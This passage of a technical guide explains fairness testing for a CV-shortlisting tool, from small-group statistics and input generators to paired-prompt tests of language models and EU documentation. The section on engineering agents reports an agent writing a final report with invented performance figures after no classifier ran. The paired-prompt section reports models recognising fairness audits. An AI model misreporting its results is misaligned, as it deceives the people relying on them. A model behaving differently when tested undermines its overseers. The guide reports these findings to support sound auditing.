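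Ferrara and colleagues calculated how extreme a result must be before it counts as evidence that a tool disfavors a group. If the tool rejects half of all applicants, it must reject at least 9 members of a group of 10. Selective employers are especially hard to audit. If the tool rejects 90 percent of applicants, even the rejection of everyone in a group counts as evidence only if the group has at least 35 members.

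A fixed threshold gives unstable results for small groups. Ferrara and colleagues randomly divided the COMPAS data on reoffending into training and test sets in 20 different ways. For one small group, the gap exceeded a 10-point threshold for unfairness in about half of the splits, but their interval method did not establish unfairness in any of them. In a second dataset, on income, a large group had a gap below the threshold that was too consistent to be due to chance. Their procedure uses the ordinary formula when each count in the comparison is at least 30, as all four are in the example. Otherwise, it uses a simulation suited to small numbers.

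Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Even if all 30 groups are treated equally, tests at the 95 percent level will flag one or two of them on average. Roy and colleagues use a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged. The company should record a group that is too small to test as "unresolved", never as "passed". It should then either have someone read that group's applications or pool data from several employers.

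### Searching for discriminatory inputs

Artificial applicants are cheap, and nobody has to label them. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, introduced a tool called Themis that generates them. Applied to a shortlisting tool that takes sex as an input, it would work as follows:

1. The engineer lists the valid inputs, such as 0 to 40 years of experience, the possible degrees, and sex.
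2. Themis makes up a random applicant and runs the shortlisting tool.
3. It changes only the applicant's sex and runs the tool again.
4. If the decision changes, it counts that applicant as a case of discrimination.
5. It repeats this until the margin of error is as small as the engineer asked for.

A random sample of about 860 applicants is enough to measure a share of around 10 percent to within 2 percentage points. The method doesn't require knowing who is qualified, because it only checks whether the two decisions match.

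Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight decision systems on income and credit data, including 12 versions designed to avoid discrimination. One of these 12, a decision tree, was trained to treat men and women alike. The shares of men and women receiving the favourable result differed by only 0.52 percentage points, yet changing the person's gender reversed the decision in 11.27 percent of cases. The tree favoured men in some circumstances and women in others, so the differences nearly cancelled out overall. Changing race reversed 38.4 percent of its decisions. A team that repairs one kind of discrimination should therefore test for the others again.

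Some randomly generated applicants may be impossible, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years' experience. The 11.27 percent is a share of generated applicants, and the share among real applicants could be higher or lower. Themis can also use a set of realistic applications that the engineer supplies.

Random search is slow when discriminatory inputs are rare. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) describes how the Aequitas test generator searches in two phases. The generator first tries random inputs until it finds some where changing the protected attribute changes the decision. It then makes small changes to the other attributes of those inputs, such as five years' experience instead of four, and tests each new input the same way. This helps because similar inputs usually get similar outputs, so discriminatory inputs tend to cluster. The generator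 also learns which changes most often produce discriminatory inputs and favours them. It can retrain the model on the inputs it finds, according to *Machine Learning Testing* (2019). An unrelated audit toolkit, also called Aequitas, calculates group measures from a table of decisions and generates no inputs.

Later methods use the model's gradients to move quickly towards the border between acceptance and rejection, where a small change is most likely to alter the decision. Papers often compare these methods by how many discriminatory inputs each one finds. That count is useful when the aim is to find faults, but it is a poor measure of how unfair a product is, because it partly depends on how long and how cleverly someone searched.

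A *metamorphic relation* is a rule about how the output should respond to a known change in the input. It lets an engineer test a score without knowing what the correct score is. For the shortlisting tool, three such rules might be:

- Replacing "Thomas" with "Anna" must not change the score.
- Listing the same jobs in a different layout must not change the score.
- Adding a required licence must never lower the score, and it must raise a woman's score as much as an otherwise identical man's.

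Chen et al. describe BiasFinder, a tool that automates part of this for text. It finds the words that reveal a person's group, turns the text into a template, and fills in alternatives. Engineers still have to read a sample of the results, because some substitutions make the text inconsistent. If "Thomas" becomes "Anna" but the next sentence still says "he", a change in the model's score could come from the mismatch rather than from the person's gender.

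### Why changing one attribute misses proxies

The shortlisting tool in the example does not receive the applicant's sex, so it will get a perfect result on a test that changes "male" to "female" and checks whether any decision changes. Yet it fails to shortlist 30 percent of qualified women, perhaps because it deducts points for career breaks.

In 2016, Amazon's software chose areas for free same-day delivery without using race, but it left out minority neighbourhoods, often when it included every surrounding neighbourhood. Galhotra and colleagues recommend testing for this kind of discrimination on a realistic population, in which race and address are linked.

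The engineer can look for proxies by training a small model to predict an applicant's sex from the tool's inputs. If the predictions are accurate, the inputs contain information about sex that the tool could use too. The engineer can then add a two-year career break to otherwise identical CVs and measure the drop in score. An equal drop for men and women can still amount to disparate impact if more women take such breaks. To measure the size of that harm, the engineer has to compare the scores of real applicants, because edited CVs don't show how common the breaks are in each group.

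### What the toolkits do

Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 are free programming libraries. An engineer gives Fairlearn the true labels, the model's decisions and each person's group, and it calculates any chosen measure for each group, along with the differences and ratios between groups. It can also retrain a model under a fairness constraint or choose a separate cut-off for each group. AI Fairness 360 offers a larger collection of measures and repair methods, from reweighting the training data to adjusting the model's finished decisions.

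Either library would calculate the 10-point gap in seconds, but the company would still have to judge whether its labels are sound, which measure suits hiring, and whether 120 qualified women are a large enough sample. An engineer who prints only the two rates will miss the uncertainty in them. Fairlearn can estimate an interval by resampling, but the engineer has to request it. *From Literature to Practice* (Nguyen, 2024) evaluated fairness testing tools for use in industry and found that most had serious weaknesses in user-friendliness, documentation and configurability.

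### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

If employers never recorded applicants' ethnicity, the company can ask people for it, infer it from other data or involve a third party. Each method adds a different kind of error.

Asking people for their demographic data is likely to remain the best option for many organisations in the short term, according to the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in *Improving responsible access to demographic data to address bias* (2023). But the nonprofit Partnership on AI warns that self-reported data are often incomplete, unreliable and unrepresentative. Suppose a company's hiring tool shortlists 80 percent of qualified majority applicants but only 70 of 100 qualified minority applicants. If 50 of those 100 report their group, and 40 of the 50 were shortlisted, the company will calculate a minority rate of 80 percent and see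 no gap. This could easily happen if it asks after sending out rejections. The company should ask everyone when they apply, keep the answers away from recruiters, and report how many people declined to answer.

Privacy protection can encourage people to answer demographic questions. Partnership on AI describes how Apple uses differential privacy when checking whether its digital identity cards work equally well for different groups. Users can choose to share demographic data, and the technique adds random noise so that nobody can learn an individual's answer. The noise largely averages out in a big group but can make results for a small one unreliable.

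**Inference from names and addresses.** Guessing a person's group from their name or address creates errors that can shrink or inflate the measured gap. Suppose a program guesses sex from first names and is wrong for a random 10 percent of both men and women. Some men are then counted as women and some women as men, which shrinks the 10-point gap to 7.4. A true gap of 6.5 points would appear as 4.8, just under the threshold. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) proves that the error grows with both the proxy's error rate and the true gap.

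Mistakes that are linked to the outcome can instead make a disparity look larger than it is. American analysts often infer race from surname and neighbourhood. If the method labels Black people in prosperous, mostly white districts as white, the remaining "Black" group will be poorer than the real one, and its results may look worse. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) gave the first theoretical account of such overestimates. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) notes that the result can also depend heavily on how confident a guess must be before the analyst uses it. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proposes reporting the whole range of disparities that fit the data instead of a single figure.

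When a recruiter discriminates by name, ethnicity inferred from the name may reveal this better than the applicant's own answer, because the recruiter is reacting to the ethnicity the name suggests. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit accepts inference in such cases, and also where the results identify no individual or where no realistic alternative exists.

A **trusted third party** can hold the demographic data, match them to the tool's decisions and return only group results. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) lists the weaknesses of this arrangement: the third party still needs a high response rate if people volunteer their data, the company can't check or correct the records, and the transfer creates another place from which data can leak. The service may also be hard to buy. *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer*, a UK government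 report, identified no intermediary offering it in Britain. In the EU, the ban on passing on sensitive data collected for bias testing adds a legal obstacle.

Cryptography can reduce how much anyone has to share. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) presents a design for hiring in which the employer and a third party each hold one part of every applicant's answer to a demographic question. For example, if 1 stands for "woman", the employer might hold 734 and the third party −733. Neither number alone reveals the answer, but a joint calculation can add them and output only the rates for each group. The paper checks the design on synthetic data. The design does not solve the problem of who volunteers an answer, and small groups remain difficult.

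### Repairing the tool

An engineer can intervene at three stages.

| Stage | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The data: correct labels, more examples, or more weight on a neglected group | More examples do not help if the labels or inputs are poor. |
| During training | The goal: a penalty for gaps between groups, alongside the usual penalty for errors | The model may learn to remove chance gaps in small groups. |
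| After training | The result: adjusted scores, or a separate cut-off for each group | The system must know each person's group when it decides. |

Roy and colleagues compared two ways to repair a model after training, using 16 simulated disease tasks. They measured the gaps between groups in true positive and false positive rates and took the larger one. Using a separate cut-off for each group reduced this gap in all 48 test runs, by an average of 28.5 points. Recalibrating each group's scores, so that a predicted risk of 20 percent matched an actual risk of 20 percent, reduced it in only 19 runs, which means better calibration did not guarantee more equal error rates.

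A hospital might consider separate cut-offs, but American law forbids them in hiring. The shortlisting company has to find a fix that applies the same rule to everyone, such as no longer deducting points for career breaks.

Lawyers call such a change a *less discriminatory alternative*. Under American employment law, an employer can show that a practice with a disparate impact is necessary for the job and still lose, if the applicant identifies another practice that would serve the employer's needs with less impact and the employer refuses to adopt it. To search for alternatives systematically, a developer can set a minimum accuracy, train many versions of the tool with different inputs, labels and settings, and find the version with the smallest gap among those that are accurate enough. Models with almost the same overall accuracy often make different mistakes, so the search may reduce the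 gap with little loss of accuracy. The developer should also keep the rejected versions' results, because they help to show whether a better option was available.

### Testing the repair on fresh data

When a company picks the version with the smallest measured gap, chance affects the choice, so the measured gap tends to be smaller than the true one. Suppose the company trains 50 versions that all have a true gap of 10 points, and measures each on a separate sample as large as the present one. The smallest measured gap would be about zero on average. If the company measures all the versions on the same applicants, their errors overlap, so the gap is understated by less, but it is still understated.

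*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes a similar problem within training, which it calls fairness overfitting. A model trained to reduce gaps between many small groups fits chance differences and loses accuracy by correcting for unfairness that was never there. The paper proposes reducing the penalty on gaps that the data don't support and certifying the result on held-out data.

The company needs three separate sets of applicants: one to train the versions, one to choose among them, and one to test the chosen version. The 1,000 past applicants can no longer serve as the final test, because the company has read the rejected women's applications and changed the tool in response. It needs a new sample of applicants as version 2.0 of the dataset. If the repaired tool fails on that sample, the company can't keep drawing new ones until the tool passes. It should decide in advance how many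 times it will test the tool and record every result.

After release, the team should rerun the tests whenever it retrains the model, changes the cut-off, supports another language or sells to a different kind of employer. It should also watch for gradual drift in the results. Roy and colleagues tried an alarm that adds up small deviations over time and goes off when the total crosses a limit. How often it missed changes or raised false alarms depended far more on which simulated group of patients it monitored than on the disease. A limit tuned on one employer's applicants may therefore work badly for another's.

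### What practitioners do

Few teams seem to work like this. In *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people at one large South American software company in June and July 2024. Nine were data scientists and only four were testers. Their four projects covered sign language translation, models for the energy industry, language models in education, and facial recognition.

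The participants tested three things: whether the system worked for diverse people, whether the model behaved consistently, and whether the data were balanced. They had four main strategies, mostly improvised:

- They tested and adjusted the model repeatedly.
- They altered data or created artificial examples.
- They calculated measures such as accuracy, precision and recall.
- They used generative AI tools to add variety to the data or find patterns in it.

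Adding artificial images to a training set may improve a model, but it doesn't measure whether the model is fair. Accuracy, precision and recall (also called the true positive rate) reveal unfairness only if someone calculates them for each group. One participant recognised that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data are unbalanced.

The participants struggled with poor or unrepresentative data, lack of time, missing tools and measures, gaps in the team's knowledge, and models whose behaviour they couldn't explain. Several had not thoroughly tested what would happen if the data changed sharply. Data scientists and programmers did most of the fairness testing, so the people who built a model often checked it too.

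The interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes, and none of the projects ranked job applicants. But De Souza Santos and colleagues compared the answers with test plans and other internal documents, which makes the findings more credible than interviews alone would be. They used GPT-4 Omni to extract relevant passages from the transcripts and checked a random 20 percent of the extracts by hand. The study is good evidence of how these teams worked, but only weak evidence of how common their habits are.

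### Asking an AI agent to build a fair model

Companies can now give much of this work to engineering agents, AI systems that write, run and improve the code for a model. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) tests whether asking such agents for fairness is enough. The researchers had two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, build classifiers for melanoma, a skin cancer. They gave the agents more than 17,000 images labelled by skin tone, then tested the classifiers on 656 separate images, balanced between light and dark skin.

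The study used four prompts. The first did not mention fairness, the second added "Be fair towards skin tone", the third asked for a minimal performance gap between light and dark skin, and the fourth also suggested repair methods. Each of the two agents ran seven times on each prompt, for 56 runs in all.

Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. All the agents' classifiers scored at least 10 points below a panel of dermatologists. They also did worse than classifiers written by human experts on both overall performance and fairness, and their results varied much more.

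The code helps explain why the fairness prompts failed. With the first two prompts, AIDE's programs never used the skin-tone column. With the third, 3 of 7 measured the gap between skin tones and tried to reduce it. With the fourth, all 7 did, often by giving more weight to some skin tones, but the gap did not shrink. Performance on the darkest skin was often close to guessing, and changing the weights could not fix that. With the fourth prompt, only 2 of MLZero's 7 programs applied such a repair, and they had no more success.

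The agents ran on older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026. The study also covered only one task, melanoma, with seven runs per prompt. The more lasting lesson comes from a software fault in AIDE, which let the agent write a final report with invented performance figures in some runs where no classifier had executed successfully. A company that uses an agent should keep the final test data out of the agent's reach, run the finished model itself and calculate the results for each group from the model's actual decisions.

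## Testing products built on language models

Suppose the company rebuilds its shortlisting tool on a general language model rented from another firm. For each application, the tool sends the model a prompt containing instructions, the job advert, the employer's description of itself and the CV. The model returns a score from 0 to 100 and a short summary for the recruiter. The company must still compare true positive rates on real applicants, as it did with the old tool, but this no longer covers everything that can go wrong.

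A language model's output varies between runs, so the same CV may score 71 on one call and 64 on the next. Engineers often set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to zero. This reduces the variation but does not remove it. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) sent an open model three identical requests at temperature zero and got two different decisions.

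A company that builds a product on another company's language model can't inspect the model's training data, so it can't look there for the cause of a bad result. The prompt is also part of the system, and rewording it may change which job applicants a hiring tool shortlists. The supplier may also replace the model, in which case earlier test results no longer describe the current product.

### Paired prompts

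A paired-prompt test gives the model the same application twice, changing only the name or pronoun. If "Thomas" reliably scores higher than "Anna" with the same CV, the name caused the difference. The method comes from field experiments in which researchers answer job adverts with invented CVs. In a 2004 American experiment, CVs with typically White names drew 50 percent more replies than identical CVs with typically Black names.

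Like the earlier tests that change only one attribute, paired prompts detect direct discrimination but miss disparate impact. They also provide little evidence about a product that hides names, since other details can reveal a person's background. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) removed fields such as names and gave every CV the same language skills. Open models still identified the intended ethnic background in 76 percent of cases, from community work, activities and interests. However, the CVs' scores barely differed, so a model that can infer ethnicity does not necessarily use it in scoring.

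A name can suggest social class and birthplace as well as sex and ethnicity. Morla and colleagues found that two models judged Hispanic names to belong to foreign-born people in 70 and 100 percent of ratings, against at most 10 percent for Black and White names. A low score for "José" might therefore reflect how the model responds to immigrants. The company should use many names for each group and check that no single name produces the result.

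Models can also recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, showed models four applications side by side that were identical except for the names. The models always ranked them equal, and when asked what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. This test does not show how a model ranks real candidates, who differ in many ways. Their better version mixes strong and weak CVs and rotates the names so that each group gets each quality of CV equally often. With this version, only 2 percent of the models' unprompted answers mentioned a fairness test.

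### Question sets

Before companies used language models to make decisions, researchers mostly tested them with fixed sets of questions. The best known set is BBQ, from 2022. In a typical question, the model reads about two people and has to say which of them did something, with no evidence either way. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the person who fits a stereotype gets a worse score.

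BBQ measures stereotyping in answers. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, distinguishes this from bias in allocation, meaning who gets a job or money. A model can answer every BBQ question correctly and still score Anna's CV lower than Thomas's. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then memorise the answers. Morla and colleagues keep part of their benchmark private for this reason, and mark the private questions with a rare string of characters. If a model reproduces the string, the questions have probably leaked. The company can use a public benchmark to rule out a bad model with little effort, but a good score does not justify releasing a hiring tool.

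### Grading free text

The summaries need a different test, because a recruiter may respond to their tone. Suppose the model writes that Thomas "led the project" but that Anna, with an identical CV, "supported the project". An engineer can have people grade such summaries for accuracy and for how much credit they give the candidate, though this is slow. The graders may share the bias under test, so they should see the text without the name. Two people should grade the same sample independently, to show how much the grades depend on the grader.

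A second language model can grade thousands of summaries, but it has biases of its own. Chen and Xiao had nine models compare pairs of CVs. When the models had to choose one, they overwhelmingly picked whichever CV came first, which produced an apparent impact ratio of 0.39 that looks like severe discrimination. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine called at least 94 percent of the pairs equal, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. A company that uses a model as a grader should allow ties, present each pair in both orders, and check a sample of the grades against human ones.

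Group averages can hide the effect of a candidate's name on CV summaries written by language models. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) used four models to generate nearly a million summaries, changing only the names on the CVs. The factual sentences stayed much the same, but the sentence assessing the candidate's fit varied more. Two grading models then scored the candidates. Swapping the name changed the pass-or-fail result in 9 to 10 percent of pairs when the graders were given only the assessing sentence, against 3 to 6 percent when they were given the CV itself. No group gained consistently, so a comparison of group averages would have found almost nothing, even though an individual applicant could lose an interview because of a name.

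### Adding the real setting

A model can pass a paired test in a bare prompt and fail the same test inside the product. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using real CVs from information technology workers and changing names and pronouns to signal race and sex. Every prompt included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate.

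With the simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's text, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White candidates with the same CVs. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. The models also favoured women over men, generally by a smaller margin.

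Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking the three commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the racial gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought it back. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex. The model's reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it would not have exposed this bias. In one case, the model accepted a Black woman for her long technical experience but rejected a White man with the same CV, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

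The researchers reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by finding the directions in the model's internal calculations that correspond to race and sex and setting them to a neutral value. This requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which suppliers of closed models don't provide. The experiment covered one occupation and two racial groups, and its prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. The models it tested are now old, so the gaps may be a different size in current ones.

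The wording of job adverts may also affect a model's recommendations. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that six small open models recommended women less strongly for jobs whose adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The prompts stated each candidate's sex or ethnicity outright, which few CVs do, and the researchers traced most of the effect to those labels. The adverts in the sex comparison also differed in job title as well as wording. The experiment is weak evidence about the size of the effect in a real product, but it is a good reason to vary the adverts in a test.

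Every employer supplies its own adverts and description of itself, so each customer of the shortlisting tool runs a slightly different system. The company should test with text from several real customers, including some with unusually selective vacancies.

### A plan for 40,000 calls

The company chooses 200 applications that its engineers did not use while writing the prompt. It prepares each one under names from 8 groups, men and women from four ethnic groups, and calls the model 25 times for each group:

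200 × 8 × 25 = 40,000 calls

The 25 calls use five different names, five times each. Many of the applications should be borderline, because a name has little room to change the decision on a clearly strong or weak one. In Morla and colleagues' hiring test, their main model advanced 99 percent of the strong candidates, 51 percent of the borderline ones and almost none of the weak ones. The engineer should send the calls in random order, so that a change at the supplier halfway through does not affect one group more than another. The engineer should also use the same temperature as the product. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering it just to get steadier results, because that changes the behaviour under test.

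Scores will differ because some applicants are better than others, because the model is partly random, and perhaps because of the names. To remove the differences in quality, the engineer averages the 25 scores for each group within each application, subtracts one group's average from another's, and averages the 200 differences. The spread among scores from calls with exactly the same text measures the randomness.

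The 25 repeats are not 25 independent cases. Suppose the tool treats 199 applications identically under every name, but always shortlists the last one under a woman's name and always rejects it under a man's. Counting calls gives 25 disagreements out of 25 in favour of women, which would happen by chance about once in 34 million tries, but all 25 come from a single CV. Across the 200 applications, the gap is 0.5 percentage points with a standard error of 0.5, which is no evidence of a general preference for women.

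For scores, the standard error of the gap between two groups is roughly

√[(a² + 2r²/K) / n]

Here n is the number of applications and K the number of calls per group. The standard deviation r measures how much scores vary between calls for the same application and group, and a measures how much the true effect of the name varies between applications. If r is 5 points and a is 6, the standard error is 0.44 points. If White women then average 0.6 points more than White men, the 95 percent interval is about −0.3 to 1.5, so the result is inconclusive. An engineer who treated the 5,000 pairs of calls as independent would get an interval of about 0.3 to 0.9 and report a preference for women. Miller found a similar error in a published reading test, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

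The formula also shows how to spend the calls.

| Applications | Calls per group for each application | Total calls | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25 | 40,000 | 0.44 points |
| 200 | 5 | 8,000 | 0.48 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 40,000 | 0.21 points |

With these numbers, four-fifths of the calls add almost no precision, and the company would do much better to find 800 more applications. If a were only 1 point, though, going from 5 to 25 calls would cut the standard error from 0.23 to 0.12. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when researchers compare two models on the same questions, randomness between runs usually matters more than the choice of questions. A pilot with 50 applications, each run five times for each of two groups, would take 500 calls and show which case applies.

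Comparing eight groups at once can also make chance differences look like disparity. The gap between the highest and lowest of eight averages is usually larger than the gap between two, even when names have no effect. Morla and colleagues calculate that it is about 2.5 times as large if the randomness follows a bell curve. In an early draft, they compared the spread among six groups with the difference between two repeat runs, got a ratio of 2.4 and mistakenly reported substantial disparity, when chance alone would have produced a ratio of 2.25.

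They recommend a shuffling test instead. For the shortlisting tool, it works as follows:

1. The engineer calculates the eight group averages over all 200 applications and notes the gap between the highest and the lowest.
2. A program shuffles the eight group labels at random within each application and calculates the gap again.
3. It repeats this 10,000 times.
4. If only 1 percent of the shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation.

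Nghiem and colleagues found that in 72 to 88 percent of the cases where a new name greatly changed the sentence assessing an applicant, rerunning the model without changing the name also changed the sentence greatly. The finished product could therefore assess each applicant twice and send the unstable cases to a person, without knowing anyone's sex or ethnicity.

### What experiments on hiring have found

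Two other experiments show how widely the results differ. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same pairs of CVs for about 6,000 real American job adverts. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, used 4,100 CVs set in Singapore, with no names but with details such as languages and hobbies.

| Experiment | Models and design | Result in hiring |
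|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | 8 models; real CVs with company context | Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points, favouring Black and female candidates |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models; 24,024 pairs of CVs for each | GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points; the 13 later models showed no clear gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.0 |
| Morla and colleagues | 4 models; 24 invented candidates under six groups of names | Clear group differences in 4 of 14 tests, with White men lowest by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 |
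| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 models from 2026; 12 invented candidates under 40 names | Black and White interview rates within 0.2 points of each other, a difference that chance can explain |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | 6 small open models; varied job adverts | Lower scores for women or non-White candidates with some wordings |
| Tan and colleagues | CVs without names, in Singapore | Preference for details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men |

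Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favoured White names, GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that suppliers' efforts to remove bias first overcorrected and then improved. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their evidence for the earlier period comes from a single model.

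Test results also depend on the question put to the model. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them. In Lukk's experiment on requests for financial help, 14 models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some minorities when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring and did not find it.

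Experiments also signal ethnicity in different ways, such as an American name, a stated ethnic label or a hobby in Singapore, and there is no reason to expect all three to produce bias in the same direction. Design mistakes can also create an apparent bias. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale after a change of wording, but the two groups had received different applications. The gap shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared matching applications.

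Most recently, Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no bias based on names in short, plain prompts. This doesn't overturn the result from Karvonen and Marks, who also found almost no bias until they added company context. None of the later experiments in the table adds that context when testing current models, so a builder can't assume the problem has gone away.

Because the bias can go in either direction, the company needs a limit that covers both. Its existing requirement only stops the tool from selecting qualified women less often than qualified men, so a tool that marked men down for their names would pass. The company could add: "Changing only the name shall not change the average score by more than 2 points between any two of the eight groups, at a confidence level of 95 percent."

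### What to ask of the supplier

The supplier knows how it trained the model, and the company knows what its product does. The written agreement between them under the AI Act is a good place to settle what each will provide.

| The company should ask the supplier for | The company must test itself |
|---|---|
| A fixed version of the model, with its exact identifier in every response | The finished tool, with its real prompt and settings |
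| Notice before that version changes or disappears, and time to run both versions | Adverts and company descriptions from several customers |
| Results of its own bias tests, with the prompts and sample sizes | True positive rates for real men and women |
| A list of public benchmarks that it found in the training data | Proxies such as career breaks, colleges and hobbies |
| Uses that it advises against, and known weaknesses | The summaries, and what recruiters do with them |
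| Permission to run and publish fairness tests | Every language in which the tool reads CVs |

The version identifier is easy to overlook. Some of Morla and colleagues' data came through software that accepted only a general product name and did not report which version had produced the responses, so nobody can establish exactly which models they tested. A company with the same gap in its logs could not reconstruct how an applicant who complained had been rejected. The supplier's bias results, usually published in its system card, help the company choose a model, but the supplier did not run those tests with the company's prompt.

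### When to test again

The company should repeat the full plan on the occasions that called for retesting the old tool, and also when the supplier changes the model, an engineer changes the prompt or the temperature, or the tool starts asking the model to reason first. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, adding a sentence about selectivity to the prompt, which an engineer may regard as a minor edit, was enough to bring the bias back.

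To judge a new version of the model, the engineer runs the same applications through the old and new versions and compares the results case by case. Some results will differ by chance. To measure how much, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also compares two batches of output from one unchanged model. It sets in advance how small a change must be to count as no change. The company can use the same method to catch changes that the supplier doesn't announce, by sending a small, fixed set of applications every week and running the full test plan if the scores change more than the unchanged model's did.

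## Writing model cards and technical files

The company now has a failed test, a repaired tool and a folder of dated results. Employers, regulators and applicants each need different parts of that record, and several standard documents exist for sharing them. These documents overlap a good deal, so a company can fill in most of them from one good set of records.

### The documents and their readers

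A *model card* is a short structured document stating a model's intended use, test results by group and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the format, with a length of one or two pages and nine parts:

1. Model details: the developer, date, version, type of model, licence and an address for questions.
2. Intended use: the planned uses and users, and uses that a reader might wrongly assume are safe.
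3. Factors: the groups, equipment and surroundings that may change how well the model works.
4. Metrics: the measures, the cut-off and the method of estimating uncertainty.
5. Evaluation data: the test data, and why the developer chose them.
6. Training data: the same information where possible, or at least how the data divide between groups.
7. Quantitative analyses: results for each factor and for combinations of factors.
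8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and what the developer did about them.
9. Caveats and recommendations: anything else a user should know, such as groups missing from the test.

If the developer knows that a factor matters but didn't test it, the card should explain why. The example card for a smile detector in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists skin type as relevant but reports results only by age and gender, because the photographs weren't labeled for skin type. When the detector reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

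A *datasheet* describes a dataset instead of a model. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), with questions about why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, what it can be used for, and how it will be distributed and maintained. They advise reading all the questions before collecting any data. If the company does this, it will record which assessor judged each applicant, information it can't easily reconstruct two years later.

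IBM researchers proposed the *FactSheet* in 2018 to document a whole AI service, which may combine several models. They based it on the declarations of conformity that suppliers in other industries publish. AI laboratories publish a *system card* with a major new model. It usually covers the model and its safeguards, and much of it concerns safety tests.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for suppliers of general-purpose models contains a *Model Documentation Form*, which brings together information the AI Act requires from them. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XI*, a copy of the Act's text, lists what suppliers must document, including a model's architecture, number of parameters and acceptable uses. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* covers what they must give to companies that build on their models. Enforcement has begun, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model suppliers on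 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

| Document | Main readers | What they can learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Buyers and developers | Intended uses, results by group, known limits | How the rest of the product affects people |
| Datasheet | People who create or reuse a dataset | Where the data came from and who labelled them | How a model trained on the data behaves |
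| FactSheet | Customers of an AI service | The service's purpose, performance and security | Whether the supplier's statements are true |
| System card | Users of a general model, and researchers | Safety tests and safeguards | How the model behaves with the company's own prompt |
| Model Documentation Form | Authorities, and firms that build on the model | Design, training, licence and permitted uses | Whether a hiring tool built on the model is fair |
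| Annex IV technical file | Authorities and outside assessors | Design, data, tests, risks, oversight and monitoring | What applicants and the public may know |

### What the technical file must contain

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents of the technical file under nine headings, and much of the fairness work from earlier stages has a place there:

- The design section must explain the main choices and the assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people affected. It must also record any trade-offs between technical solutions. The company can explain here why it ruled out separate cut-offs for men and women.
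- The data section must state where the training data came from, how the company selected them, and how it labelled and cleaned them.
- The testing section must include the measures of potentially discriminatory effects, along with test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.
- The section on performance must give the accuracy for specific groups and the foreseeable sources of discrimination.
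- The company must explain why its performance measures suit the system. Its reasons for choosing the true positive rate belong here.

The file must also describe the risk management system, changes to the product and the plan for monitoring it after release. It must include the signed declaration of conformity and a list of the harmonised standards the provider applied. A provider that applied none must describe its own solutions in detail, so the lack of a standard for bias testing makes the file longer. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the file for ten years after the product goes on sale.

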